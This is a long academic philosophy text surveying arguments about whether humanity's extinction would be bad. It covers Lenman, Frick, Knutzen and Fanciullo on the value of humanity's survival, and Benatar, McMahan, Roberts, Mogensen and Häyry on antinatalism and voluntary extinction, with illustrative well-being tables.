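In *On becoming extinct*, the philosopher James Lenman (2002) explains our dismay at extinction by comparing it to personal infertility and connecting it with the ordinary wish to leave behind something we value. A couple who have always planned to have children may be devastated to learn that they cannot, and a generation that learns it will be the last may similarly lose some of its most cherished hopes. The comparison shows how extinction could be bad for living people without assuming that it is good to create happy lives. It also suggests that extinction should matter less to a generation that never counted on having successors, just as infertility matters less to the many people who do not want children.

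Lenman thinks these reasons belong to particular generations and that other considerations can outweigh them. Some generation has to be the last, and he sees no obvious difference, from an impersonal standpoint, whether it is this one or a later one. Handfield agrees that the misfortune is unavoidable but denies that the reasons for and against postponing it cancel out. The same illustrative numbers show why.

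| Generation | Well-being if the fifth is last | Well-being if the sixth is last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 9 | 10 |
| Fourth | 8 | 9 |
| Fifth | 7 | 8 |
| Sixth | – | 7 |

In both histories, three generations fall short of 10, by a total of 6, which is Lenman's point. But if the fifth generation has children, its members gain 1 each. Members of the third and fourth generations gain 1 too, if the later success of people's projects can still benefit them after they die. The sixth generation is now the unlucky one, but its members have lost nothing, because they would otherwise never have existed. So the living have a person-affecting reason to postpone the end, and there is no such reason against it on behalf of the people they create.

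Handfield considers this the most powerful kind of reason we have for prolonging the species. Even Narveson, who is neutral about making happy people, could accept it, since it concerns only the well-being of people who exist anyway. It weakens the argument that a childless end would be better for us and worse for nobody, because such an end isn't better for us if being the last generation reduces our well-being enough.

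However, this reason is only as strong as the benefit to the living. If the burden of raising the sixth generation were greater than 1 for each member of the fifth, the fifth would do better to stop. In the unanimous decision that Finneron-Burns describes, many people may not want to raise children and may have no projects that need successors. If so, Handfield's argument gives them little reason to continue.

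Reasons of this kind also leave out how badly the new people's lives might go, and Handfield later uses this omission to argue that humanity may one day have to end itself deliberately. If the new lives would be good, postponing the end seems to wrong nobody. Unlike children whose parents deliberately made them infertile, members of the sixth generation cannot complain that someone else has made the choice for them, because they can have children of their own and have the same reason to do so as their parents had.

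## Whether humanity's end is a loss in itself: Lenman's rhinoceros and Frick's reply

Handfield's reason for delaying the end depends on what living people would gain from having successors. Suppose they would gain nothing, because they have no projects that need successors and no wish to raise children, and suppose nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. Then no person, actual or possible, has a complaint about a contented end.

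Humanity's end might still be a loss in itself. When a snail species dies out on a remote island, people who have never seen one can be sorry, and not on behalf of the snails that will never hatch. Someone could likewise mourn humanity itself, apart from the people who would have belonged to it. Lenman argues that even if a species has value apart from its members, that value gives us no impersonal reason to care whether the species ends sooner or later.

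### More rhinos later or more rhinos now

Lenman's example is the white rhinoceros. If the value of white rhinos is a reason to have more generations of them, it seems to be an equally good reason to have more of them now. One reserve might support 1,000 rhinos in each of twenty generations, and another 10,000 in each of two. Both would have 20,000 rhinos in total, so if the value depends on the number of rhinos, lasting longer doesn't make the first reserve better.

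Perhaps it matters only that there are some white rhinos, not how many. But there have already been white rhinos, and nothing that happens later can change that. Similarly, we can be glad that human history contains jazz, and think it would have been poorer without it, but it doesn't follow that history keeps getting better as long as people keep playing jazz.

If human beings are like rhinos and jazz in this respect, the universe may be better for having had us in it without being better the longer we stay. Lenman concludes that, since humanity has to die out at some time, the exact date does not matter impersonally. The personal wish for successors is still reasonable, but it can go too far, as it would in people determined to have children no matter how bad the children's lives were likely to be.

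The certainty that humanity will end adds little to Lenman's argument. Everyone dies, but it is still worse to die at thirty than at eighty. Lenman can reply that someone who dies at thirty loses fifty years, while nobody loses anything if humanity ends early. But this reply assumes that a species' survival doesn't matter apart from what individuals gain or lose, so his case depends mostly on the rhinoceros argument. There he considers only two ways of valuing a species, counting its members and being glad that it has existed, and Johann Frick's reply relies on a third.

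### Frick's argument from final value

Frick presents what he calls the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity in the same 2017 paper as the Argument from Additional Lives. In outline, it runs:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Part of responding appropriately to a thing with final value is being disposed to preserve it.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

To support the first premise, Frick points to human capacities such as language, moral thought, art, science and a sense of history. He also compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, which many people already value for their own sake.

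The second premise answers Lenman. A town that values its medieval bridge repairs it, and building nine copies elsewhere would not make up for letting it collapse. Similarly, doubling the number of white rhinos alive today would not create a second species of white rhino. The species survives only if there are later generations. A reason to preserve it is therefore a reason to have more generations, but a reason to have more rhinos now only if the extra animals make the species safer.

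The argument also makes it less important that humanity is certain to end eventually. The bridge will collapse one day, but the town's engineers have a reason to repair it this year, and their successors will have the same reason. On Frick's view, every generation likewise has a reason to keep humanity going.

Lenman could still ask whether a history in which the bridge stands for 900 years is better than one in which it stands for 800. Frick doesn't need to answer, because his argument is about how people should treat a valuable thing that already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar conservatism, on which we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. The town can value its bridge in this way without thinking that every river should have one. So Frick's argument gives us reason not to end humanity and reason to mourn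 its end, but it gives less support to the claim that a shorter human history is a worse outcome. It also gives no obvious reason to create human beings in a universe that never had any.

This fits Frick's view that a future person's happiness is not a reason to create that person. It also offers a way out of McMahan's dilemma, because even a very strong reason to preserve humanity requires only enough people to sustain it in good health. In a crowded world, a couple who decide against a third child don't make humanity any less safe, whereas the last fertile generation would end humanity by having no children.

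Frick can also agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because only the first destroys humanity. But if a few million people stayed away from Singer's party and raised families, humanity would survive, so Frick's objection to the party would be much weaker. A supporter of the total view would still object to the loss of all the other happy people who could have lived.

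The second premise is less secure for some valuable things than for others, because some are better for coming to an end. People who love fireworks do not want the display to last all night, and endless further chapters would not improve a great novel. Frick needs humanity to be more like the bridge than the novel. His comparison with cultures helps, since a culture has no natural ending, but a person who finds the contented end fitting may be thinking of humanity as a story that can end well.

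### Humans who live like mayflies

Frick imagines human beings who live like mayflies. We can picture each generation dying before the next one hatches, so that nobody meets a parent or a child or inherits a history. Humanity survives, but without two of the things people value most about it.

The example suggests another difference between having more people now and having more generations. Parenthood and history require people who live at different times. If a trillion people lived at once, with no predecessors or successors, none of them would be parents and they would have very little history. So if parenthood and history are part of what makes humanity valuable, a larger population cannot replace a longer line of generations.

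But the same example makes it harder to say what we have reason to preserve. If the mayfly people are still worth preserving, humanity's value cannot depend entirely on parenthood and history. If they are not, the survival of the species isn't enough, and we have to say which features of human life must survive with it. Finneron-Burns observes that what would count as humanity's extinction depends on what we value about humans.

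One candidate is rational activity, which includes most of the capacities on Frick's list. On this view, postponing extinction matters because it keeps such activity going. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton argues that this view has the same problems as the utilitarian one and that they are harder to solve. Critics of utilitarianism object that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, and it is at least as plausible that we have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people. Clifton also thinks it matters terribly whether extinction prevents a utopia but not whether it prevents a dystopia, even if the dystopia would contain more total happiness, and an efficient tyranny could presumably contain plenty of rational activity too.

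Frick can answer that he wants to preserve humanity, which already exists, and not to produce as much rational activity as possible. This answers the complaint about making rational people, but not the objection about tyranny, because humanity would survive under a tyranny.

To allow for bad futures, Frick says that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". If our descendants' lives would not be worth living, he thinks this reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". Other things could outweigh it, including a strong wish not to have children. Frick's argument therefore shows at most that we have a reason against a contented end, and leaves open whether people who chose one would be acting wrongly.

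### Bennett's adventure

Many people who imagine humanity ending soon feel that it would be too early. Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, shared this feeling and held a view much like Narveson's. He counted only the welfare of people who do or will exist, so he saw no reason to create happy people for their own sake.

Bennett nevertheless hoped that humanity would continue. He thought it would be a shame for such an exciting story to stop soon, with some of its "long-term endeavours" unfinished. He even raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business. But he treated his hope as a personal preference, not as a principle that other people ought to accept. If he was right, a last generation that would rather stop differs from him only in taste and has made no mistake.

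### Knutzen's defence of unfinished projects

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to find a reason in Bennett's remark that would apply even to people who don't share Bennett's taste. He thinks it would be valuable to complete, or at least advance, certain projects that humanity has already begun, and that extinction is bad partly because it would prevent this. His account has almost the same name as Kaczmarek and Beard's, but he is sceptical of duties to the dead and does not rely on them.

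Knutzen distinguishes two ways a future can be valuable. Something has "perpetuation-value" if it is good to keep it going, and "progress-value" if it is good to bring it closer to completion. Happiness has perpetuation-value, and Knutzen thinks art does too, since art has no goal that artists could one day reach. Picasso reportedly said after seeing the ancient paintings in the Lascaux cave that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science does have a goal, to understand nature systematically. The limits of the human mind may eventually stop progress towards it, but people can still get closer.

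Knutzen draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote that among humans "the species has a progress as well as the individual". Each generation can build on what earlier ones learned. Knutzen rejects two assumptions common in older theories of progress, that it was guaranteed and that Europe was leading the way. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so he thinks they have hardly started to explore what their culture can do.

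Progress-value offers a new answer to Lenman's question about the date of humanity's end. Another century may bring physicists closer to a unified theory, though it would bring jazz no closer to completion. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners share in the victory even though they die before the finish, but the team does not finish unless someone runs the last lap, however many people ran the earlier ones.

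The comparison with a race does not fully restore the difference between having more people now and having more people later. In science, unlike in a race, a larger team may finish sooner. If a huge generation of scientists could learn in fifty years what smaller generations would learn in a thousand, progress-value would not favour the longer history. Knutzen seems willing to accept this. He describes a choice between a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare, but he thinks the shorter one is more meaningful.

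The project must also have a goal worth reaching. A climber has no reason to reach the top merely because she has started, and humanity has no reason to finish a project merely because it has begun one. Knutzen excludes moral goals such as ending hunger and injustice. They are urgent, but they concern how people should live if humanity continues, not why it should continue. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to continue. He seems right about hunger, which would also end if humanity did. He is less convincing about a just world community, which Parfit's second group prized alongside the sciences and the arts. If understanding nature would be a great achievement for humanity, learning to live justly might be one too.

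To test whether scientific progress matters only because it improves people's lives, Knutzen supposes that later generations will be exactly as well off with or without a unified theory of physical forces. He still finds it meaningful that they might discover one. But it may be hard to see why anyone should care about a discovery that makes nobody better off. He imagines people across the world holding up lights that form a beautiful pattern when seen from space. If nobody will ever see the pattern and the participants get nothing out of it, the exercise is pointless, and perhaps the pattern of human discovery is pointless in the same way.

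Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. This explains why it is good for people to do science, but it is a weaker reason against a contented end, after which nobody will be left to wonder about anything. People who already think knowledge is valuable even if it makes nobody's life better will accept that the missing discoveries are a loss. Others will think that unanswered questions stop mattering when nobody is there to ask them.

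### Does humanity's own value add anything?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against "additional value views", on which humanity's continued existence has some value beyond the welfare of future people. He counts Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard among their supporters. He prefers the "welfare aggregation view", which, like the total view, judges humanity's future by its sum of welfare.

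Fanciullo begins with cases that seem easy. Extinction is better than an endless future in which everyone is miserable. He expects supporters of additional value to agree that it is also better than a future in which every life is barely not worth living. He presumes everybody will think extinction is worse than a future in which every life is barely worth living. He then moves from the good future to the bad one by making one life at a time slightly worse, and asks at what point extinction becomes better.

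Fanciullo's futures contain indefinitely many lives, but a smaller example shows the problem. Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, and each life is worth either 1 or −1. Suppose also that humanity's survival is worth 100 in itself, and that extinction is worth 0.

| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Total welfare | Total including humanity's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
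| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

On the welfare aggregation view, extinction becomes better as soon as total welfare falls below zero. If humanity's survival is worth an additional 100, extinction becomes better only when fewer than 450 lives are worth living. But the 100 is invented, and a different figure would move the boundary. Fanciullo thinks supporters of additional value have no principled way to choose a figure. They could say that extinction is already better when 499 lives are worth living and 501 are not. But then making a single life slightly worse is enough to outweigh humanity's supposedly great value, and their view hardly differs from his.

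They could also say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo illustrates this with an example from Parfit. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. This blurs the boundary, but at some point in the series the future must still become definitely worse than extinction, and Fanciullo again sees no principled way to say where.

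Fanciullo admits that he has not shown additional value views to be false, since there could be a fact about how much humanity's survival is worth even if we cannot discover it. But he thinks our inability to say how much it is worth should make us suspicious of these views, especially when a simpler view is available.

That suspicion would apply to many other values. Nobody can calculate how many hours of traffic delay would justify demolishing the medieval bridge, yet few people conclude that the bridge has no value in itself. The welfare aggregation view also needs figures that are hard to justify. Whether a life is worth living depends on how much joy makes up for a year of pain, and a small change in that amount can turn a slightly positive total into a negative one.

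Fanciullo's series also tests humanity's value only in choices where extinction benefits no one. Glover's drug and Singer's party both benefit the living. Suppose future people would have 1,000 units of welfare in total, and a pill that ends humanity would give the living an extra 1,050. If only welfare counts, people should take the pill, but if humanity's survival is worth another 100 units, they should refuse it. Humanity's own value could therefore change what people should do, even if that value disappeared whenever future lives would be bad overall.

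*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) distinguishes such "conditional value views" from "outright value views", on which humanity's survival has its extra value regardless. The paper argues that recent attacks on additional value succeed against outright views, but that many conditional views may avoid them entirely, though they face their own challenge. Frick's remarks about flourishing suggest a conditional view. In a simple version, humanity's survival is worth 100 if total welfare is at least zero and nothing otherwise. Making one life slightly worse could then eliminate all 100. The value could instead shrink gradually as lives got worse, but a defender of the view would have to decide how fast.

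Fanciullo's view is simpler because it counts the welfare of every possible happy person as a reason to continue. Many people in this debate, including Bennett and Frick, can't accept it because they deny that this welfare is such a reason. For them, the value of humanity or of its projects may be the only reason against stopping when the last generation is content.

### If humanity has finished its work

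Imagine that in the distant future, scientists have discovered everything that human minds can discover. Every other great project is complete. People are content, and they all decide not to have children.

Knutzen accepts that unfinished business gives these people no reason to continue. He admits that this would be implausible if his explanation of why extinction is bad were the only one, but he offers it as one among several. On his account, the date of humanity's end matters only until the work is done. An odd consequence is that each great discovery leaves humanity with slightly less reason to survive. People could always begin new projects, but Knutzen's reasons apply only to projects already under way, so they do not require anyone to invent new ones.

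The earlier cases leave open whether humanity has finished its work. The people who take Glover's drug or join Singer's party could be content and still leave physics half done, and they might also have lost interest in it. Knutzen suggests that a collective project may be meaningful only if enough people, though not everyone, find it so. If a whole generation stopped caring about science, its reason to continue might then disappear with the work unfinished, and Knutzen's view would be close to Bennett's personal preference. He could avoid this by insisting that understanding nature is worthwhile whether or not anyone still wants it, but then he would have to tell contented people that they ought to carry on with work that bores them.

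Bennett's hope might fade once the long-term endeavours were complete, although someone who enjoyed the adventure could want more of it. Lenman would see no impersonal loss in the ending, and people with nothing to hand on might also lack the personal wish for successors. On the welfare aggregation view, even with the work finished, stopping is worse than continuing if later people would have had good lives.

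Frick's reason would also still apply if science came to an end. People with nothing left to discover could still talk, love, make music and treat one another well, so humanity would be as valuable as before, and the last generation would be giving up something worth preserving. But Frick allows other considerations to outweigh this reason. Without some idea of how much humanity's survival is worth, we can't tell from his argument whether a free and settled wish to have no children would outweigh it.

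## Benatar's gradual end to childbearing

Singer's partygoers and the people in Finneron-Burns's case stop having children because they would rather not have them. David Benatar thinks people have a moral reason to stop even if they very much want children. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He also argues that it would be better if humanity died out by having fewer children and eventually none, though he doesn't expect anyone to take this advice.

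Benatar distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Someone with a painful hereditary illness might want to go on living for her friends and her work, yet decide not to conceive a child who would have the same illness. Benatar thinks no life is worth starting, although many are worth continuing. He can therefore oppose all births without recommending that anybody die.

### Pain and pleasure in four cells

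His argument compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The two cells on the right are the controversial ones. Benatar thinks absent pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it. He thinks absent pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, because he judges it by the interests of the person who would have suffered.

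Never existing is better in the first row, and existing has no advantage in the second, because the absent pleasure deprives nobody. Never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in none, so every life that contains any pain harms the person who lives it. A life with nothing bad in it would be neither a harm nor a benefit, but nobody has such a life.

It follows that a life of perfect bliss except for one pinprick would be a harm. Benatar accepts this, but says the harm would be tiny and the benefits to the parents and others would easily outweigh it. The four cells alone therefore give people very little reason not to have children. His case against having them also needs the claim that even the best lives are much worse than the people living them believe.

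Benatar defends the right-hand cells by arguing that they explain four common judgements:

- We have a duty not to create people who would suffer, but no duty to create happy people.
- A couple can decide against having a child for the child's sake, but it is odd to have a child for the child's sake.
- Parents can regret, for a miserable child's sake, that they had it. People who regret being childless regret it for their own sake.
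- We are sad for people who are suffering in a distant country, but nobody mourns the happy Martians who never lived.

### Objections to the four cells

The first judgement has other possible explanations. Perhaps we have duties not to harm people but none to make them happy, or perhaps having children demands too much. Benatar replies that most people believe in some duties to benefit others. He adds that if sacrifice were the whole explanation, we would have to create happy people whenever doing so demanded little of us. This second reply will not persuade McMahan, who would accept that we have at least some reason to create them in such cases.

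The Martian example also gives Benatar less support than he needs. Nobody rejoices that Mars is free of pain, so we may seem to feel the same about its absent pain as about its absent pleasure. Benatar answers that what matters is whether the absence of pain is welcome, and that it can be welcome without being a cause for joy. But a critic can similarly reply that absent happiness might be a loss even if it doesn't make us sad.

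It is also unclear why Benatar may judge absent pain, but not absent pleasure, by the interests of the person who would have felt it. He answers that if we judged absent pleasure this way, we would have to regret, for a possible person's sake, that the person never existed. He thinks this is plainly wrong, but McMahan, who argues for parity between the happy child and the miserable one, does not.

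Another objection comes from assigning a number to each cell of Benatar's table. Suppose a life contains 10 units of pain and 30 of pleasure. Existing scores 30 − 10 = 20. Never existing scores 10 for the absent pain and 0 for the absent pleasure. Existing is therefore better, as it is on this scoring whenever the pleasure is more than twice the pain.

In reply, Benatar imagines two men: Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who would recover slowly but never falls ill. If we scored their lives in the same way, it could be better to be Sick, provided his quick recoveries saved him enough suffering. Benatar thinks this is absurd, because the capacity to recover quickly is good for Sick but gives him no advantage over Healthy.

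That seems right about the two men, but quick recovery is useful only to someone who falls ill. Pleasure isn't just a remedy for pain, since people can enjoy music when nothing is wrong with them. Benatar acknowledges that pleasure is good in itself and quick recovery is not. He says any comparison between two existing people will have this flaw, because an existing person who lacks something good in itself is always deprived of it. This explains why he has no closer analogy, but it doesn't show that we can use the analogy to score the cells.

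Mogensen objects to the last step of the argument, in which Benatar assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. The numbers in the next table represent Csaba's well-being in each half of his life.

| Outcome | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Great happiness, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

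The life of mild pleasure contains nothing bad, so by Benatar's account it is no worse for Csaba than never existing. The other life seems better than that one, because Csaba gains 4 in the first half and loses only 2 in the second. So it can't be worse for him than never existing, even though he suffers in it. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to go through pain at one time for greater happiness at another, such as enduring a hard climb for the joy of reaching the summit.

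Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, likewise accepts the asymmetry between pain and pleasure but denies that it makes never existing better.

Some readers will think that if the asymmetry leads to Benatar's conclusion, we should give up the asymmetry. Benatar warns that many intuitions that once seemed obvious, such as the belief that slavery was acceptable, were prejudices. He also thinks evolution has biased people in favour of having children and made them too optimistic about their own lives. But his four supporting judgements are intuitions about having children too, so he can't distrust all such intuitions. Mogensen's objection is more damaging, because someone can accept it and keep all four judgements.

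### What the last people would suffer

Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people die at the end of their natural lives and nobody replaces them. He prefers dying-extinction because it cuts no life short and avoids the wrong of killing. But it would be hard on the last people, whose hopes for the future would go unfulfilled and who would have nobody younger to grow food, keep order, run hospitals and care homes, or bury the dead.

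A shrinking population is made worse off in two ways. If births fall quickly, there are too few workers to support the old, even if the population is still large. A population can also become too small for some purposes, whatever the ages of its members. Benatar's extreme example is Eve, who would have no human company after Adam's death if they had no children.

Kenton Engel, in Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox*, objects that Benatar treats the last generation as one group and ignores who would suffer most. As doctors and farmers became scarce, the rich could still pay for their services, while poor people would lose them much sooner. This is a serious objection to ending births in a world as unequal as ours, but a weaker one to dying out in general, because people could agree to share food and care before they stopped having children.

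Benatar's main reply to worries about hardship is that humanity will end eventually, and some generation will face that hardship whenever it does. Delaying the end only postpones the hardship and adds all the people who live in the meantime. If every couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. Benatar sees this as an enormous amount of avoidable suffering, though a couple who expected those descendants to flourish might see it as a reason to have children. Handfield argued that each generation has a reason to have successors, because successors make its own life go better. Benatar can agree about the benefit, but he thinks it doesn't justify the harm to the successors.

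Benatar has little sympathy for the idea that a world without humans would be deficient because it would lack moral agents and rational thought. He asks whether the world is better for containing six-legged animals, and whether it would be better still if it also contained seven-legged ones. He thinks people who value a world with beings like themselves in it have an inflated sense of their own importance. Frick could reply that he wants to preserve something valuable that already exists, which doesn't commit him to wanting new kinds of valuable things. Benatar also holds that any value moral agents and rational thought add to the world would be too small to outweigh the suffering in human lives.

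### Creating some people to help the last

If births stopped today, billions of people would grow old without successors. Far fewer would if births declined over several generations, but a gradual decline would require creating new people, and Benatar thinks that creating people harms them. He asks whether it could be acceptable to inflict this harm to make existing people's lives less bad.

One standard he takes seriously is to choose whatever causes the least total harm. Suppose there are 800 people, each new generation is half the size of the one before, an ordinary life contains 10 units of harm, and being in the last generation adds 20 more. The table omits the ordinary harm to the original 800 because it is the same in every row.

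| Further generations | New people | Ordinary harm to new people | Extra harm to last generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 700 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

Here a gradual end is better than an immediate one, but the result depends on how quickly the population shrinks. In Benatar's own illustration, people reproduce at about three-quarters of the replacement rate. One further generation would then contain 600 people and bring the total to 18,000, which is worse than stopping at once. If each generation is half the size of the one before, phasing out births reduces total harm only when the extra hardship of being last is greater than the harm in an ordinary life. If each is three-quarters of the size, the extra hardship must be more than three times that harm.

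This is a difficulty for Benatar because he thinks ordinary lives are very bad and doubts that the last people would suffer more than many people in every generation already do. Both beliefs favour stopping at once. A faster decline would need fewer new people but would leave fewer workers to support each old person, an effect the table doesn't include. Benatar concedes that it isn't clear whether a gradual end would reduce total harm.

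The other standard he takes seriously concerns rights. Surgeons may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even if the patient would suffer more without it than the donor would from losing it. Similarly, it may be wrong to create people so that they can look after us, especially if they will then face the lonely end we have avoided. Benatar suggests there could be an unusual right not to be created, which nobody has until someone violates it. If this right is absolute, people should have no more children, whatever happens to the last generation. If it is weaker, they may create some children to prevent a much greater harm to others.

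Benatar argues that neither standard excuses parents today. The question arises only when a population is shrinking very rapidly or has become tiny, and even then creating new people is acceptable only as a step towards ending childbearing.

### McMahan's distant planet

Someone can reject Benatar's four cells and still think, like Holtug, that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction because some future people would be miserable.

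The asymmetry does not imply that every birth is bad. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes two ways the good things in a life might matter. They might give us a reason to create the person, and they might cancel out the bad things in the same life. Most people seem to assume that they do only the second. If they did neither, parents would need a justification, such as a benefit to themselves or others, for having even a very happy child. McMahan finds the common assumption ad hoc, because he knows of no reason why happiness should cancel out suffering without also being a reason to create someone.

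According to McMahan, Christopher Belshaw holds that pleasure can make up for suffering only if the person wants that pleasure. Babies have no desires about their future lives, so on this view nothing makes up for their suffering, and it is wrong to create them. McMahan replies by imagining an infant who may or may not live to thirty. If we could ensure, without making anyone worse off, that the child's life at thirty would contain more good things, we would have a reason to do so, even though the infant has no desire for them. If that is right, good things can matter before anyone wants them, and Belshaw's argument from the asymmetry to antinatalism fails.

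Even if happiness can cancel suffering within a life, some lives will still be miserable overall. In an example of McMahan's that Roberts discusses, we can populate a distant planet with a huge number of new people. Statistically, most of them are certain to have good lives and a much smaller number bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing, the bad ones require us to leave the planet empty. McMahan finds this hard to believe and concludes that the good lives must count in favour of populating the planet. The last generation able to have children would face a similar choice about the Earth.

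Roberts agrees that we may populate the planet, but she argues from the prospects of each possible person, not from the idea that some people's happiness makes up for other people's misery. Suppose that ninety of every hundred settlers will have a well-being of 10 and the other ten will have −10. Before anyone knows who will be in which group, each has a nine in ten chance of a good life and an expected well-being of 8. Roberts compares this with a parent whose child will have a lifetime well-being of zero unless the parent takes a risk that would probably give the child a very good life but might give it a terrible one. She thinks that if the parent may take that risk, we may populate the planet.

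The comparison can be challenged. Benatar discusses the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that we may break an unconscious stranger's arm to save her life but not to give her a superb memory. People who never exist do not need rescuing, so creating them seems more like improving the stranger's memory than saving her life. Parents may take some risks to benefit a child who can't consent, but that child already exists and somebody has to make decisions for it.

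Roberts's defence also depends on not knowing who will be miserable. If we knew which ten people would suffer but could not create the other ninety without them, those ten would have no good prospects to justify creating them. The choice would be much harder to defend, although the same people would suffer.

Roberts thinks we may populate the planet, though she ranks the populated world as worse than the empty one. Her reasoning, applied to the Earth, would allow people to go on having children even if a childless end would be the better outcome. It would also allow the last generation to stop, because she thinks leaving people out of existence is permissible too.

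### Mogensen's case that an empty world need not be better

Mogensen denies that the procreation asymmetry makes the empty world better. His earlier example with Afryea can be adapted to a planet with room for a hundred people.

| Outcome | Ninety people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Empty planet | – | – |
| Modest lives | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly good lives | 10 | −10 |

Neutrality implies that the empty planet is not better than the planet of modest lives. In the last row, ninety of the same people gain 9 each and ten lose 11 each. If this change is an improvement, the empty planet is not better than the planet in the last row either.

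Roberts's restriction on neutrality blocks the first step. Ninety of the people with modest lives could have had 10, so she can rank the modest planet below the empty one.

An antinatalist could object to the other step. Moving from modest to mostly good lives makes ten people wretched so that ninety others can be happier, and some people will deny that this is an improvement, however many benefit. Benatar similarly thinks that within a single life, no amount of pleasure can compensate for pain above a certain threshold. But someone can accept the procreation asymmetry without this additional claim about severe suffering, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that humanity should die out.

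Mogensen's argument does not show that the populated planet is better. Neutrality can cancel the benefits of having children, just as it cancelled the partygoers' gain from having none. Suppose a woman would have a well-being of 5 without a child, while with a child she would have 6 and the child 1. Having the child seems to benefit her and harm no one. But an outcome where she and the child both had 5 would be better than that one, and by neutrality even this outcome is not better than her having no child. So it is also not better for her to have 6 and the child 1 than for her to have no child.

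### Häyry's defence of voluntary childlessness

Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, defends voluntary extinction without relying on Benatar's four cells. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) call the argument from the asymmetry of good and bad "incomprehensible" and are unconvinced by the argument that all lives are of poor quality.

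Häyry and Sukenick base their own argument on meaning. Life involves suffering, which might be tolerable if life had a purpose, but they believe the universe doesn't supply one. Having children gives many people's lives meaning, but Häyry and Sukenick think it can do this reliably only because adults teach children to value parenthood before the children are old enough to form their own goals. They regard this teaching as manipulation and think parents corrupt themselves morally by taking part in it.

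Many parents pressure their children to have families, but people could have children without doing this. Häyry and Sukenick would expect children raised without that pressure to find less meaning in becoming parents. If many of them still wanted families and found them fulfilling, the argument would be much weaker.

In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), Häyry argues instead from a form of negative utilitarianism, a family of theories that give priority to reducing suffering. He thinks his version justifies an end to human reproduction and to the breeding of factory-farmed animals. Critics of negative utilitarianism often say it would also justify painlessly killing everyone, but Häyry supports only voluntary extinction.

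A voluntary end requires nearly everyone to accept some such argument. Häyry and Sukenick do not claim their conclusions are valid for everybody, and they expect people with different temperaments and beliefs to reject some of their premises. If enough of those people keep having children, humanity will survive, and on Häyry's view nobody may stop them by force.

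## Ending while life is still good, and painless destruction to stop suffering

Benatar thinks that no life is worth starting. Even someone who disagrees may have to consider a time when new lives would be too bad to start. Handfield argues that such a time will almost certainly come if humanity lasts long enough, and that it would then be better for people to have no more children. Yet Handfield also argues that each generation has a reason to put off humanity's end.

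### Better-with and Better-without

A death harms a person only if she would otherwise have had something worth living for. Handfield applies the same test to the species. Humanity can't last forever, because the stars will eventually burn out and leave too little energy for life, so the alternative to ending soon is ending later. How bad it would be to end soon depends on what the extra time would have been like. He judges that time by two principles:

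- **Better-with:** if everyone in a population would be above some sufficiently high level of well-being, it is better that the population exists.
- **Better-without:** if everyone in it would be below some sufficiently low level, it is better that the population does not exist.

Handfield accepts Better-with partly to make his task harder. He thinks theories on which new people add nothing to the world deserve more credence than they usually get, but he wants to show that even people who welcome additional good lives should expect to favour an end one day. The two levels may be far apart, and neither principle applies to a generation that falls between them, so people can't use the principles to work out exactly when to stop.

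Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each person gains 1 from each of the next three generations, but that the planet is now becoming less habitable. The private goods of five equally large generations are 7, 5, 3, −4 and −9.

| Generation | Well-being if the third is last | Well-being if the fourth is last | Well-being if the fifth is last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 8 |
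| Third | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | – | −4 | −3 |
| Fifth | – | – | −9 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 11 |

The total is highest if the third generation stops, while its members' lives are still good. But they would each gain 1 by having children, whose lives would be at −4. If they do, the fourth generation can in turn ease its misery slightly by creating people at −9. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. He adds that if creating wretched people harms them, the third generation may even have a duty to stop, since many people believe that we may not harm the innocent for our own benefit.

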